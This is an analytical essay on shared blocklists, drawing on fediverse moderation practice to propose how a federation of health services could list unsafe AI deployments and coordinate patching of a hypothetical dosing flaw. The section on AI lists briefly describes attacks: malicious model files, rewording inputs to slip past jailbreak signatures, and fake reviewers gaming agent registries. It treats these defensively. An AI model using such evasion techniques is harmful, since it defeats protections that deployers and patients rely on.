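Gehl (2025), in *Fediverse Blocklists*, argues that listing a server is both a moral act, because it condemns the server, and an administrative one, because it gives other administrators a file that cuts the server off. This creates three problems. A list of names omits the reasons for including them. A server is either on the list or not, however minor its offense. Lists also tend to grow as people add to them and copy them.

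Maintainers have partial remedies for each of these problems. They publish their criteria separately, offer several versions with different thresholds, and hear appeals. Gehl, who has run fediverse servers and interviewed list maintainers, also sees a benefit in compiling a list, because the people doing it have to settle what they mean by harassment. But maintainers do not much like lists either. Jaz-Michael King of IFTAS called them "a terrible tool" and compared them to a hammer in a toolbox with very little else in it.

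A block can also separate people who depend on one another. *A Blocklist is a Boundary* (Melder, Lerner and DeVito, 2025) examines this tension between protecting a community and *mutual aid*, in which members support each other directly. In an older case from Twitter, a user quoted by The Nexus of Privacy said that a popular blocklist had included many trans artists who had done nothing wrong, and that some of them lost all their income from music and commissions. The user had taken in a friend who could no longer pay the rent. This is one person's account of a list that blocked individuals, but blocking a server cuts off everyone on it at once.

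Consensus does not necessarily prevent this kind of harm. IFTAS warns that CARIAD reflects the views of large, mostly white and Western services, which are reluctant to block one another but quicker to block a small server. A list of unsafe AI deployments could have a similar bias. If it depended on reports from large hospitals, it might miss an assistant that gives bad advice only in a minority language, and it might wrongly include a small clinic whose set-up is unusual but safe.

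### How often a careful list is wrong

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 nodes are unsafe. A reviewer flags 80% of the unsafe nodes but also, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. The reviewer's list will have 24 unsafe nodes on it and about 48 safe ones, so it is right only 33% of the time:

(0.80 × 30) / (0.80 × 30 + 0.05 × 970) = 24 / 72.5 ≈ 33%

There are so many safe nodes that even a reviewer with a small error rate wrongly flags more of them than there are unsafe nodes to find. If 300 of the nodes were unsafe, 87% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct.

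Suppose three reviewers with these error rates work independently, and a consensus list includes any node that at least two of them flag. If each reviewer flags a node with probability *p*, the list includes it with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. That probability is 89.6% for an unsafe node and 0.7% for a safe one.

| Rule for listing a node | Unsafe nodes listed, out of 30 | Safe nodes listed, out of 970 | Share of entries that are right |
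|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 24 | 48.5 | 33% |
| Two of three independent reviewers flag it | 26.9 | 7 | 79% |
| All three independent reviewers flag it | 15.4 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Two of three flag it, but the second copies the first | 24 | 48.5 | 33% |

Requiring all three to agree removes nearly every false positive, but the list then misses about half the unsafe nodes. Garden Fence has the same trade-off, and its documentation warns administrators that they may want to block other servers too.

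If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's list, the two-of-three rule gives no benefit, because each of the first reviewer's mistakes gets two votes and the third reviewer's opinion never matters. To guard against this, Seirdy may raise the number of votes required when a new source list looks too much like Tier-0 or another source, which is why the threshold is 15 and not 13 or 14.

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Three organizations that test assistants with the same faulty questions will wrongly flag the same nodes. The error rates here are invented, and neither Zhang, Hwang and colleagues nor Gehl measured how often real lists are wrong. But an operator deciding whether to trust a list should ask how the reviewers reached their decisions as well as how many agreed.

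### Why mistakes outlast their correction

When a maintainer removes a server from a list, servers that have already imported the list may continue to block it. Seirdy warns that even regular imports of Tier-0 do not carry retractions. An ordinary import only adds the blocks in the file. If a blocked server is missing from the file, the software leaves the block in place because it cannot distinguish a retracted entry from a block the local administrator added for another reason. Seirdy publishes a separate list of retractions, but it helps only administrators whose software uses it.

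Copying can also reinforce mistakes. If 200 administrators import a wrong entry, a consensus list may later count their blocks as 200 separate decisions. Seirdy calls this a "self-fulfilling point of no return" and avoids it by listing only servers that Seirdy's own server also blocks. Anyone who wants to get off the list then has to convince only one person, but this gives that person a lot of power.

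A mistake from 2023 shows how an entry can lose its context when it is copied from one list to another. Seirdy was helping another maintainer, Oliphant, whose largest list combined blocks from several sources. One source was a server whose only user had blocked other servers out of discomfort with discussions of sex and romance. The user had warned both maintainers about this. Seirdy's lists required wide agreement and were unaffected, but several of the personal blocks ended up on Oliphant's list. An affected administrator pointed out that these blocks could hurt queer communities. Oliphant dropped the source and stopped producing the list, but administrators who had already imported it would still have had to find and remove the bad entries themselves.

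Seirdy puts a few fake entries in each list to discourage careless imports, and asks administrators to delete or alter them. If the fake entries appear unchanged in a large server's public blocklist, its moderators probably haven't read the documentation.

A better technical solution is to publish a history of changes along with the current list. FediMod's *FIRES*, a protocol for sharing moderation advice, does this, so retractions are recorded and other software can act on them. In March 2026, *FIRES Integration* (sgrigson, 2026) proposed adding FIRES to FediBlockHole. Emelia Smith, who develops FIRES, pointed out in a code review that the importing software has to record which list recommended each block. Otherwise, a retraction from one list could remove a block that another list still recommends. When lists disagree, the software can apply the stricter recommendation, apply the milder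 one, or let the administrator decide.

IFTAS now links to a service that lets administrators subscribe to its lists through FIRES, but subscriptions can break too. IFTAS had called the address of its main CARIAD file permanent, but later announced that it would retire the file on September 30, 2026. An administrator who missed the announcement could keep using a script that no longer receives corrections.

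A successful appeal corrects the original list but may not correct copies of it. To appeal a CARIAD listing, someone must write in English from an address at the listed server and show that the problem is fixed. IFTAS says it usually handles requests within three business days and charges nothing. The Bad Space interviews the server's administrator and then holds a vote. Oliphant told Gehl that administrators could also make amends with the servers that had blocked them, since each lifted block lowers the count on a consensus list, but that few try.

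### Lists for AI models and agents

The AI lists that exist in 2026 identify different things, and none of them reliably recognizes a model after somebody has changed it.

| Type of list | What an entry identifies | How a changed version can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Model scanner results | A named model whose files appear dangerous | A copy under another name has no flag until someone scans it |
| File fingerprints | One exact file | Fine-tuning the model or converting the file changes the fingerprint |
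| Jailbreak signatures | A known harmful input, or a pattern that matches similar ones | An attacker can reword the input, and a derivative may fail on different ones |
| Agent reputation registries | An account registered for an agent | The operator can change the model behind the account or open another account |

*Model scanners* have the widest coverage. Nguyen and colleagues studied flagged models using a public database that, by April 2025, contained four million scans of 1.4 million Hugging Face repositories. The scans check a model's files, not its answers, so they would miss the dosing flaw. Developers also have to check the results. Nguyen and colleagues looked for common patterns in code that used flagged models and found no step that verified a model's origin or cleaned its files.

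Scanners also miss some of the dangers they are designed to catch. *DITTO* (2026) found two previously unexamined ways to exploit model files, which exposed weaknesses in existing scanners. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a scanner that monitors a model's behavior as it runs. The scanner found four pieces of real malware, one of which would have given an attacker remote control of a machine. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the researchers' report.

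A *file fingerprint* gives very few false positives, because two different files will practically never share one. But if the upstream developer published the fingerprint of the model with the dosing flaw, services that had fine-tuned that model would find no match, even though their assistants had the same flaw. They would have to know which model they started from and look up its fingerprint instead.

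*Jailbreak signatures* match patterns in inputs, so in principle the same list can protect unrelated models. A strict signature catches only the original wording, and loosening it may block harmless questions that resemble the jailbreak. Signatures would not help with the dosing flaw, since the input is an ordinary question from a patient.

*Agent reputation registries* come closest to a list of deployments. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose past entries nobody can alter unnoticed. Anyone can register an agent or rate one they don't control. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until May 13 and found more than 170,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 ratings.

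Most of this information was useless for judging safety. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of the agents had a valid registration file and a live service address. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like fake accounts under common control. Removing those reviewers' ratings left 16%, 78% and 87% of rated agents on the three blockchains with no valid ratings. Fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

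Fake reviewers, like copied blocklists, distort a registry by making it count one party's opinion many times. An operator could use fake reviews to hide a missing patch, and a competitor could use them to make a safe agent look dangerous. The agents' identities are also transferable, so a new owner could take over a well-rated account and run a different model behind it.

ERC-8004 handles retractions well. When a reviewer revokes a rating, the registry marks it as revoked but keeps the original, so anyone can see what changed. The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, which would be more useful for patching than ratings. But Xiong and colleagues found that nobody had put it into operation on the three blockchains during their study.

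### What a usable entry should contain

An entry should give another operator enough information to check the claim and know when to stop relying on it. The right-hand column shows what the other services might publish about the service that has not patched its assistant.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The base model, the file's fingerprint and any filters or settings that affect the flaw | A fine-tuned version of the shared base model, with no unit-conversion filter |
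| Evidence | The test, the number of tries and who ran them | Six dangerous doses in 120 questions that gave weights in pounds, tested by a neighboring service |
| Date | When somebody last tested the system | December 1, 2026 |
| Expiry | When other operators should stop relying on the entry unless someone repeats the test | December 31, 2026 |
| Appeal | Whom to contact, how to get a new test and how subscribers will learn the result | A named engineer, a new test within three working days and a correction to every subscriber |

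The maintainer cannot always publish the evidence in full. Seirdy keeps some receipts private because of the risk of harassment, and publishing the evidence for a private jailbreak would help attackers. In such cases, the maintainer could publish the test result and let a trusted outsider confirm it.

If importing software drops each entry after 90 days unless someone renews it, a mistake lasts at most 90 days after its last renewal, even if a retraction never arrives. By contrast, an entry on IFTAS's CARIAD list stays for as long as enough source servers keep their blocks, however old those blocks are. Renewal does add work, because a volunteer with a list as long as Tier-0 would have to review about four entries a day to cover it every 90 days. If the volunteer fell behind, an entry could expire and let an unsafe node back in.

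Entries about deployments need an expiry date because an operator might patch the deployment at any time. An entry about a flaw in a specific model file can stay up indefinitely if the evidence is sound, because any repair would change the file's fingerprint.

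## The minimum a federation has to agree on

The 40 health services lose most of their time on questions they never settled in advance: whom to call at each service, which model each one runs, and how long a service may wait before it acts. They could settle these in a written agreement. But every shared duty costs money and takes a decision away from someone who now makes it locally, so the agreement should contain only duties that fail when each service handles them differently.

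### When the worst-protected node sets the limit

Economists study a similar problem with public goods, such as flood defenses, which protect people whether or not they helped to pay. The usual assumption is that contributions add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described other possibilities, including the *weakest-link* case, in which everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes it as

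*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

where *xᵢ* is the contribution of member *i* and *X* is what the whole community gets. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city wall of uneven height, whose defense depends on its lowest point. Adding bricks anywhere else is a waste.

The dosing flaw differs from that wall because each service that fixes its assistant protects its own patients. If the services are the same size, fixes at 30 of them remove three quarters of the danger. By contrast, someone who wants help with a poisoning needs only one assistant that will give it. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) models the risk from such an attacker as exp(−min *xⱼ*), which depends only on the least protected node.

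Most real misusers probably give up at some point, so they fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that misusers pick services at random and that an unpatched assistant always complies.

| Unpatched services, out of 40 | Patients still exposed to the dosing flaw | A misuser who tries five services succeeds | A misuser who tries all 40 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | 25% | 78% | 100% |
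| 4 | 10% | 43% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Behavior that spreads between agents follows a third pattern. It dies out once enough nodes are immune, even if some nodes never act.

An agreement among the 40 services can do little about the determined misuser in the last column, who can download the base model and run it at home, outside the federation. That threat is a poor reason to impose heavy duties on every service, because those duties cannot remove it.

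### Why the others should pay for the weakest member

In Varian's model, each member receives a benefit *v* if the system works and bears a cost *c* for each unit of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the member who does least. Members therefore match one another's effort until more is no longer worthwhile for the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, who thus sets the reliability for everyone. If reliability depends on total effort instead, the member with the highest ratio does all the work and the rest free ride.

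Varian also concludes that when members' costs differ, a larger group makes an additive system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work very expensive.

In an invented example, 40 services share a system that works with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the lowest effort any of them makes, and each values a working system at 1. Effort costs 39 of the services 0.05 per unit, but it costs the last one, which has no engineer, 0.5. A service stops adding effort when more effort would cost it more than the added probability is worth, which happens when the probability reaches 1 − *c*, where *c* is its cost per unit. The service without an engineer therefore stops at 50%. The others would be willing to go to 95%, but they have no reason to go past 50% because only the lowest effort counts.

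The best level of effort for the group depends on the average cost, about 0.061, and would make the system work 94% of the time. The small service would not choose this level by itself, because it would bear a cost of 1.4 for a benefit of 0.94. It would end up about 0.6 worse off than before. The other 39 would together be about 13 better off, so they could pay for all of its extra work and keep most of their gain.

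There is some evidence that people cooperate in weakest-link situations, where a member who shirks cannot leave the job to somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding under this rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this prediction.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more pessimistic about AI agents. It argues that voluntary frameworks will give too little protection, because whoever pays for monitoring gets only a fraction of the benefit, and because compliance by the major actors is not enough when a system is only as secure as its least secure component. This is compatible with the experiments, which concern people who can see that their own effort counts. An operator may not know that its deployment is the least secure, or may know but be unable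 to afford the work.

Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when members know only their own costs, even the best equilibrium of the weakest-link game is inefficient. A service that cannot meet a deadline should be able to say so early without being punished.

Members can also get stuck matching one another's low effort. Varian's answer is a legal standard of due care, under which a member pays for a failure only if it did less than the standard requires. The standard also gives everyone the same target. A deadline that all 40 services have signed could work similarly.

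### Testing eight duties

One test for a proposed duty is to imagine that 39 services accept it and one does not. If the 39 still get most of the benefit, the duty can stay voluntary. It should bind everyone if the missing service undoes that benefit, or remains exposed to a danger that a measure requiring very little effort would have prevented.

| Duty | Failure it prevents | If one service opts out | Who has to take part |
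|---|---|---|---|
| A reachable contact | A warning sits in an inbox that nobody reads | Its patients stay in danger | Every node |
| A record of model versions | Nobody knows which nodes have the flaw | A missing entry tells the coordinator nothing | Every node |
| A deadline for severe flaws | Each service waits to see what the others do | Its patients stay in danger, and others may wait too | Every node |
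| Authenticated patches | An operator installs a forgery | It may install one and send bad data to others | Every node that installs patches |
| Help for small operators | A service misses a deadline it could never have met | The fund loses one contribution | Most nodes pay, and every node can call |
| Shared incident records | Nobody connects similar failures | The pattern usually still appears | Most nodes |
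| Joint testing | Faults between systems go unnoticed | Its connections go untested | Most nodes whose agents interact |
| Disconnection with appeal | Unsafe messages keep circulating, or a mistaken block stays | It can become a way around the block | Every node that exchanges messages |

The contact and the version record are the easiest to defend. They take each service perhaps an hour a month, and neither requires anyone to change an assistant. *Fediverse Governance Opportunities for Funders and Developers* (Kissane and Kazemi, 2024) gives a helpful precedent. Countries change their time zones whenever they like, and a shared database, which the internet body ICANN manages and funds, records the changes so that other people's software stays correct. A coordinator could similarly record which base model each service uses without having a say in the choice. It should keep the record private,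 because a public one would show attackers which services to target.

The federation's deadline should apply only to stopping the harm, which any manager can do within a day. Each service should set its own date for permanently repairing the model.

To authenticate a patch, its maker signs the file by adding a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Reid and colleagues recommend signing the software tools that agents share, and having a quick way to withdraw a bad release. A signature proves where a patch came from but not that it works on a particular derivative, so the acceptance test stays local.

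Incident records are still useful when some reports are missing. Suppose each service reports a failure 75% of the time. If the same flaw has caused failures at five services, the coordinator gets at least two matching reports 98% of the time. If it has caused failures at only two, the chance is 56%. Reid and colleagues would make reporting mandatory because a failure that begins in one organization may surface only in another, which is a fair objection to voluntary reporting. One compromise would be to require reports of severe harms and encourage the rest.

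Reid and colleagues also want mandatory joint testing, since no organization can inspect the others' agents or simulate them accurately. Joint testing makes sense for services whose agents book appointments with one another. It would add little for 40 copies that never interact, and the shared test environments it needs are still a research project, so this requirement can wait.

Disconnection is unusual because one exception can defeat it. If 38 services refuse dosing messages from an unpatched node but one accepts and forwards them, the messages still reach everyone. The agreement should therefore say which messages a block covers and whether members may relay them.

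### Three proposals compared

Roth and Lai make four recommendations for federated social networks: shared institutions for critical harms, transparent governance, investment in tools, and data sharing between servers. They make these partly because administrators' existing tools, such as banning a user or blocking a server, are poorly suited to coordinated manipulation. A competent manipulator spreads fake accounts across many respectable servers, so no single administrator sees anything odd, and someone has to look at the combined data to detect the pattern.

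They suggest a hub that supports outside investigators, with academics checking its work, rather than one organization that does everything. Servers could choose to adopt a trusted peer's decisions automatically, and administrators could agree to audit one another. Some interviewees also wanted a central body to represent small servers, because a company like Meta cannot negotiate with thousands of volunteers or check who they are. The 40 services have the same difficulty with a model developer, and one coordinator with a known address would make it much easier to send the services an early warning.

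In *Findings Report*, Kissane and Kazemi (2024) describe any two servers as sovereign powers with a diplomatic relationship. But Mastodon's software has no dedicated way for server teams to contact each other, so they use direct messages or personal connections. None of the administrators interviewed was unreservedly positive about shared blocklists, though several would accept recommendations sent to an inbox for them to review.

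From those interviews, they conclude that many operators, though not necessarily a majority, would work with at least one body that investigates shared threats, if it is limited, transparent and ethical. They recommend several bodies for different regions or communities instead of a global one, and want each to disclose what it gives to governments and large platforms. They also want the staff to include people who run servers. The sample consists of medium-sized servers whose teams had time for interviews, so more overworked teams might well accept more central help.

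Reid and colleagues have by far the longest list, which they divide between the agreement and the technical layer of their federated tier. Besides liability and disputes, the agreement would cover common definitions, incident reports and a response plan prepared in advance. The technical layer would include logs that nobody can secretly alter and automatic brakes. They argue that restraint has to be compulsory where agents compete for a shared resource, because an organization that holds back loses out to those that don't.

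That argument does not carry over well to patching. A health service that fixes its assistant does not lose patients to one that hasn't. It is more likely to delay because of ignorance, cost or lack of staff, and Roth and Lai's shared institution deals with those problems more directly than automatic enforcement would. But of the three, only Reid and colleagues explain how members could prove afterward what happened, by having each organization sign the log of its own agents' actions. The signature shows only that the organization stands by its account, which may still be false.

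A sensible minimum combines the response plan and signatures from Reid and colleagues, the shared help and outside scrutiny from Roth and Lai, and the narrow mandate from Kissane and Kazemi. None of the three groups tested its proposal in practice, so this selection is based on argument.

### The case for leaving things local

Communities disagree about what counts as harm. One administrator told Kissane and Kazemi that servers with different norms can coexist, and that problems are better settled between individuals than by aligning policies. Other administrators cut off servers quickly and are glad they do. Either approach can suit the people on the servers that adopt it.

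Health services would also disagree. One service's assistant might tell people who inject drugs how to lower their risk of an overdose, while another's might refuse to discuss it. If the federation classed either response as a flaw, its coordinator would be making drug policy for 40 communities. A government that funds the coordinator could then get advice it dislikes declared unsafe, and the order would reach every service within a day.

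Someone who steals the coordinator's signing key could also send a malicious patch to all 40 services at once, which would not be possible if each service chose its own software. Requiring signatures from two separate organizations would reduce this risk. Assuming each has a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, the chance that both do is 0.01%, as long as the same break-in cannot reach both.

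Supporters of coordination can reply that the services do not have to share all their values to agree that 500 milligrams is the wrong dose when the right one is 50. Roth and Lai similarly would limit the central body to spam, manipulation and other threats defined by behavior. They would not have it judge content, partly so that nobody mistakes its work for ideological censorship. They admit that the line between behavior and content can be blurry.

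The line between unsafe behavior and local disagreement is blurry in medicine too, so the list of severe harms should be short and hard to extend. To be listed, a harm might need to pose a serious risk of physical injury, have a test that any member can repeat, and be approved by nearly all the members. Giving wrong doses would qualify, but advice on drug use would not, because the services disagree about which answer is wrong. The coordinator could demand that members turn off a feature that fails the test, but it could not change an assistant or tell a service what the assistant should say.

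This does not fully answer the objection, since 36 services could still outvote four on something that matters deeply to those four. But the four could leave, and the coordinator would have no control over their systems when they did.

### Money, emergencies and outsiders

Fees could depend on the number of patients served, so that large services pay most of the cost of helping small ones. Roth and Lai's interviewees suggested a mixture of contributions from servers, users and independent funders. With a mixture, no single payer can threaten to close the coordinator. Votes should not depend on how much a service pays, because the services that need the most help would then have the least influence over that help.

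A federation also needs an organization to hold its money. Kissane and Kazemi report that few organizations will act as a legal and financial home for a small fediverse server, especially since the Open Collective Foundation dissolved. Health services could probably use an existing public body. Kissane and Kazemi also advise funders to support institutional servers only if they can run for two to four years and have a plan for an orderly shutdown. A coordinator needs a shutdown plan at least as much, because if it closes suddenly, the federation loses the contact list and the version record.

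A federation should be able to declare an emergency quickly, and the emergency order should expire soon after. For instance, any service could raise the alarm, and two duty officers from different services could confirm it by repeating the test. The order would lapse after seven days unless a majority renewed it. These numbers are suggestions. False alarms matter because closing dosing questions at 40 services for three days means 120 service-days without a feature that some patients rely on at night.

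Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has set up a way to halt failures across several platforms, and that an operator's legal protection for ordering such a halt is unclear. Members of a small federation could promise not to sue one another over a stop ordered in good faith, but that promise would not bind patients or outside companies.

Some nodes will never join. A pharmacy chain that exchanges messages with the services might refuse to disclose its model versions, and a private clinic might never hear of the agreement. The federation should still give outsiders warnings and patches, because an unpatched outsider is a danger to its own patients and perhaps to members as well. It should withhold only the details of jailbreaks that are still secret. Members could reasonably refuse dosing information from an outsider's agents until the outsider names a contact and passes the test. They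 may also have trouble confirming who runs an unfamiliar agent, because no widely trusted issuer of identities for agents exists yet, as Reid and colleagues note.

### The dosing flaw, twice

The following timelines restart the scenario on Monday, January 11, 2027, and all their dates and counts are assumptions. A node is exposed while it still has the flaw and answers dosing questions. The service that finds the flaw runs its own machines, and 12 of the other services share a hosting company.

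With no agreement, the flaw never reaches a clear end.

| Date | What happens | Exposed nodes (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | One service finds the flaw and turns off dosing questions | 39 |
| January 15 | Its engineer has emailed the 15 services whose addresses were easy to find, and six have acted | 33 |
| January 22 | The hosting company hears from a customer and adds a filter for all 12, two of which had already acted | 23 |
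| February 22 | The developer has published corrected weights, and five services have installed them | 18 |
| April 5 | A newspaper reports an overdose, and nine more services act | 9 |
| July 12 | Nine services are still exposed, and nobody knows which | 9 |

With the minimum agreement, most of the work happens on the first two days.

| Date | What happens | Exposed nodes (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
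| January 11, morning | The same service finds the flaw, turns off dosing questions and calls the coordinator | 39 |
| January 11, afternoon | Two duty officers repeat the test and declare an emergency. The version record shows that all 40 services use the same base model | 39 |
| January 12 | At the 24-hour deadline, the hosting company has protected its 12 customers and 22 other services have turned off the feature | 5 |
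| January 13 | The coordinator reaches three of the remaining five through their backup contacts | 2 |
| January 14 | The coordinator issues a signed filter that converts pounds to kilograms, and services that test it successfully reopen the feature | 2 |
| January 15 | The shared engineer turns off the feature at a service with no technical staff | 1 |
| January 18 | The last service refuses to act and appeals. The others renew the emergency and stop accepting its dosing information | 1 |
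| January 20 | An outside tester confirms the flaw, and the ministry that funds the service orders the feature off | 0 |
| March 1 | The developer publishes corrected weights | 0 |
| March 29 | All 40 services have passed an acceptance test, with either the filter or the new weights, and the coordinator closes the case | 0 |

By July 12, the federation without an agreement has accumulated 2,738 node-days of exposure, compared with 53 under the agreement. The size of that gap depends on the assumptions. If 16 services missed the 24-hour deadline instead of five, and none of them acted until January 20, the total under the agreement would be 167 node-days. That is still far lower than the total without one, because the contact list and the version record let the coordinator warn everyone on the first day.

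The result depends more on the service that refuses. Cutting it off on January 18 does not lower the total, since its own patients can still ask about doses. If the ministry had no authority over it and it remained exposed until July 12, the total would rise to 226 node-days, and that one service would account for 81% of them. The other 39 cannot fix this by adding a stricter clause to the agreement, because the service could leave.
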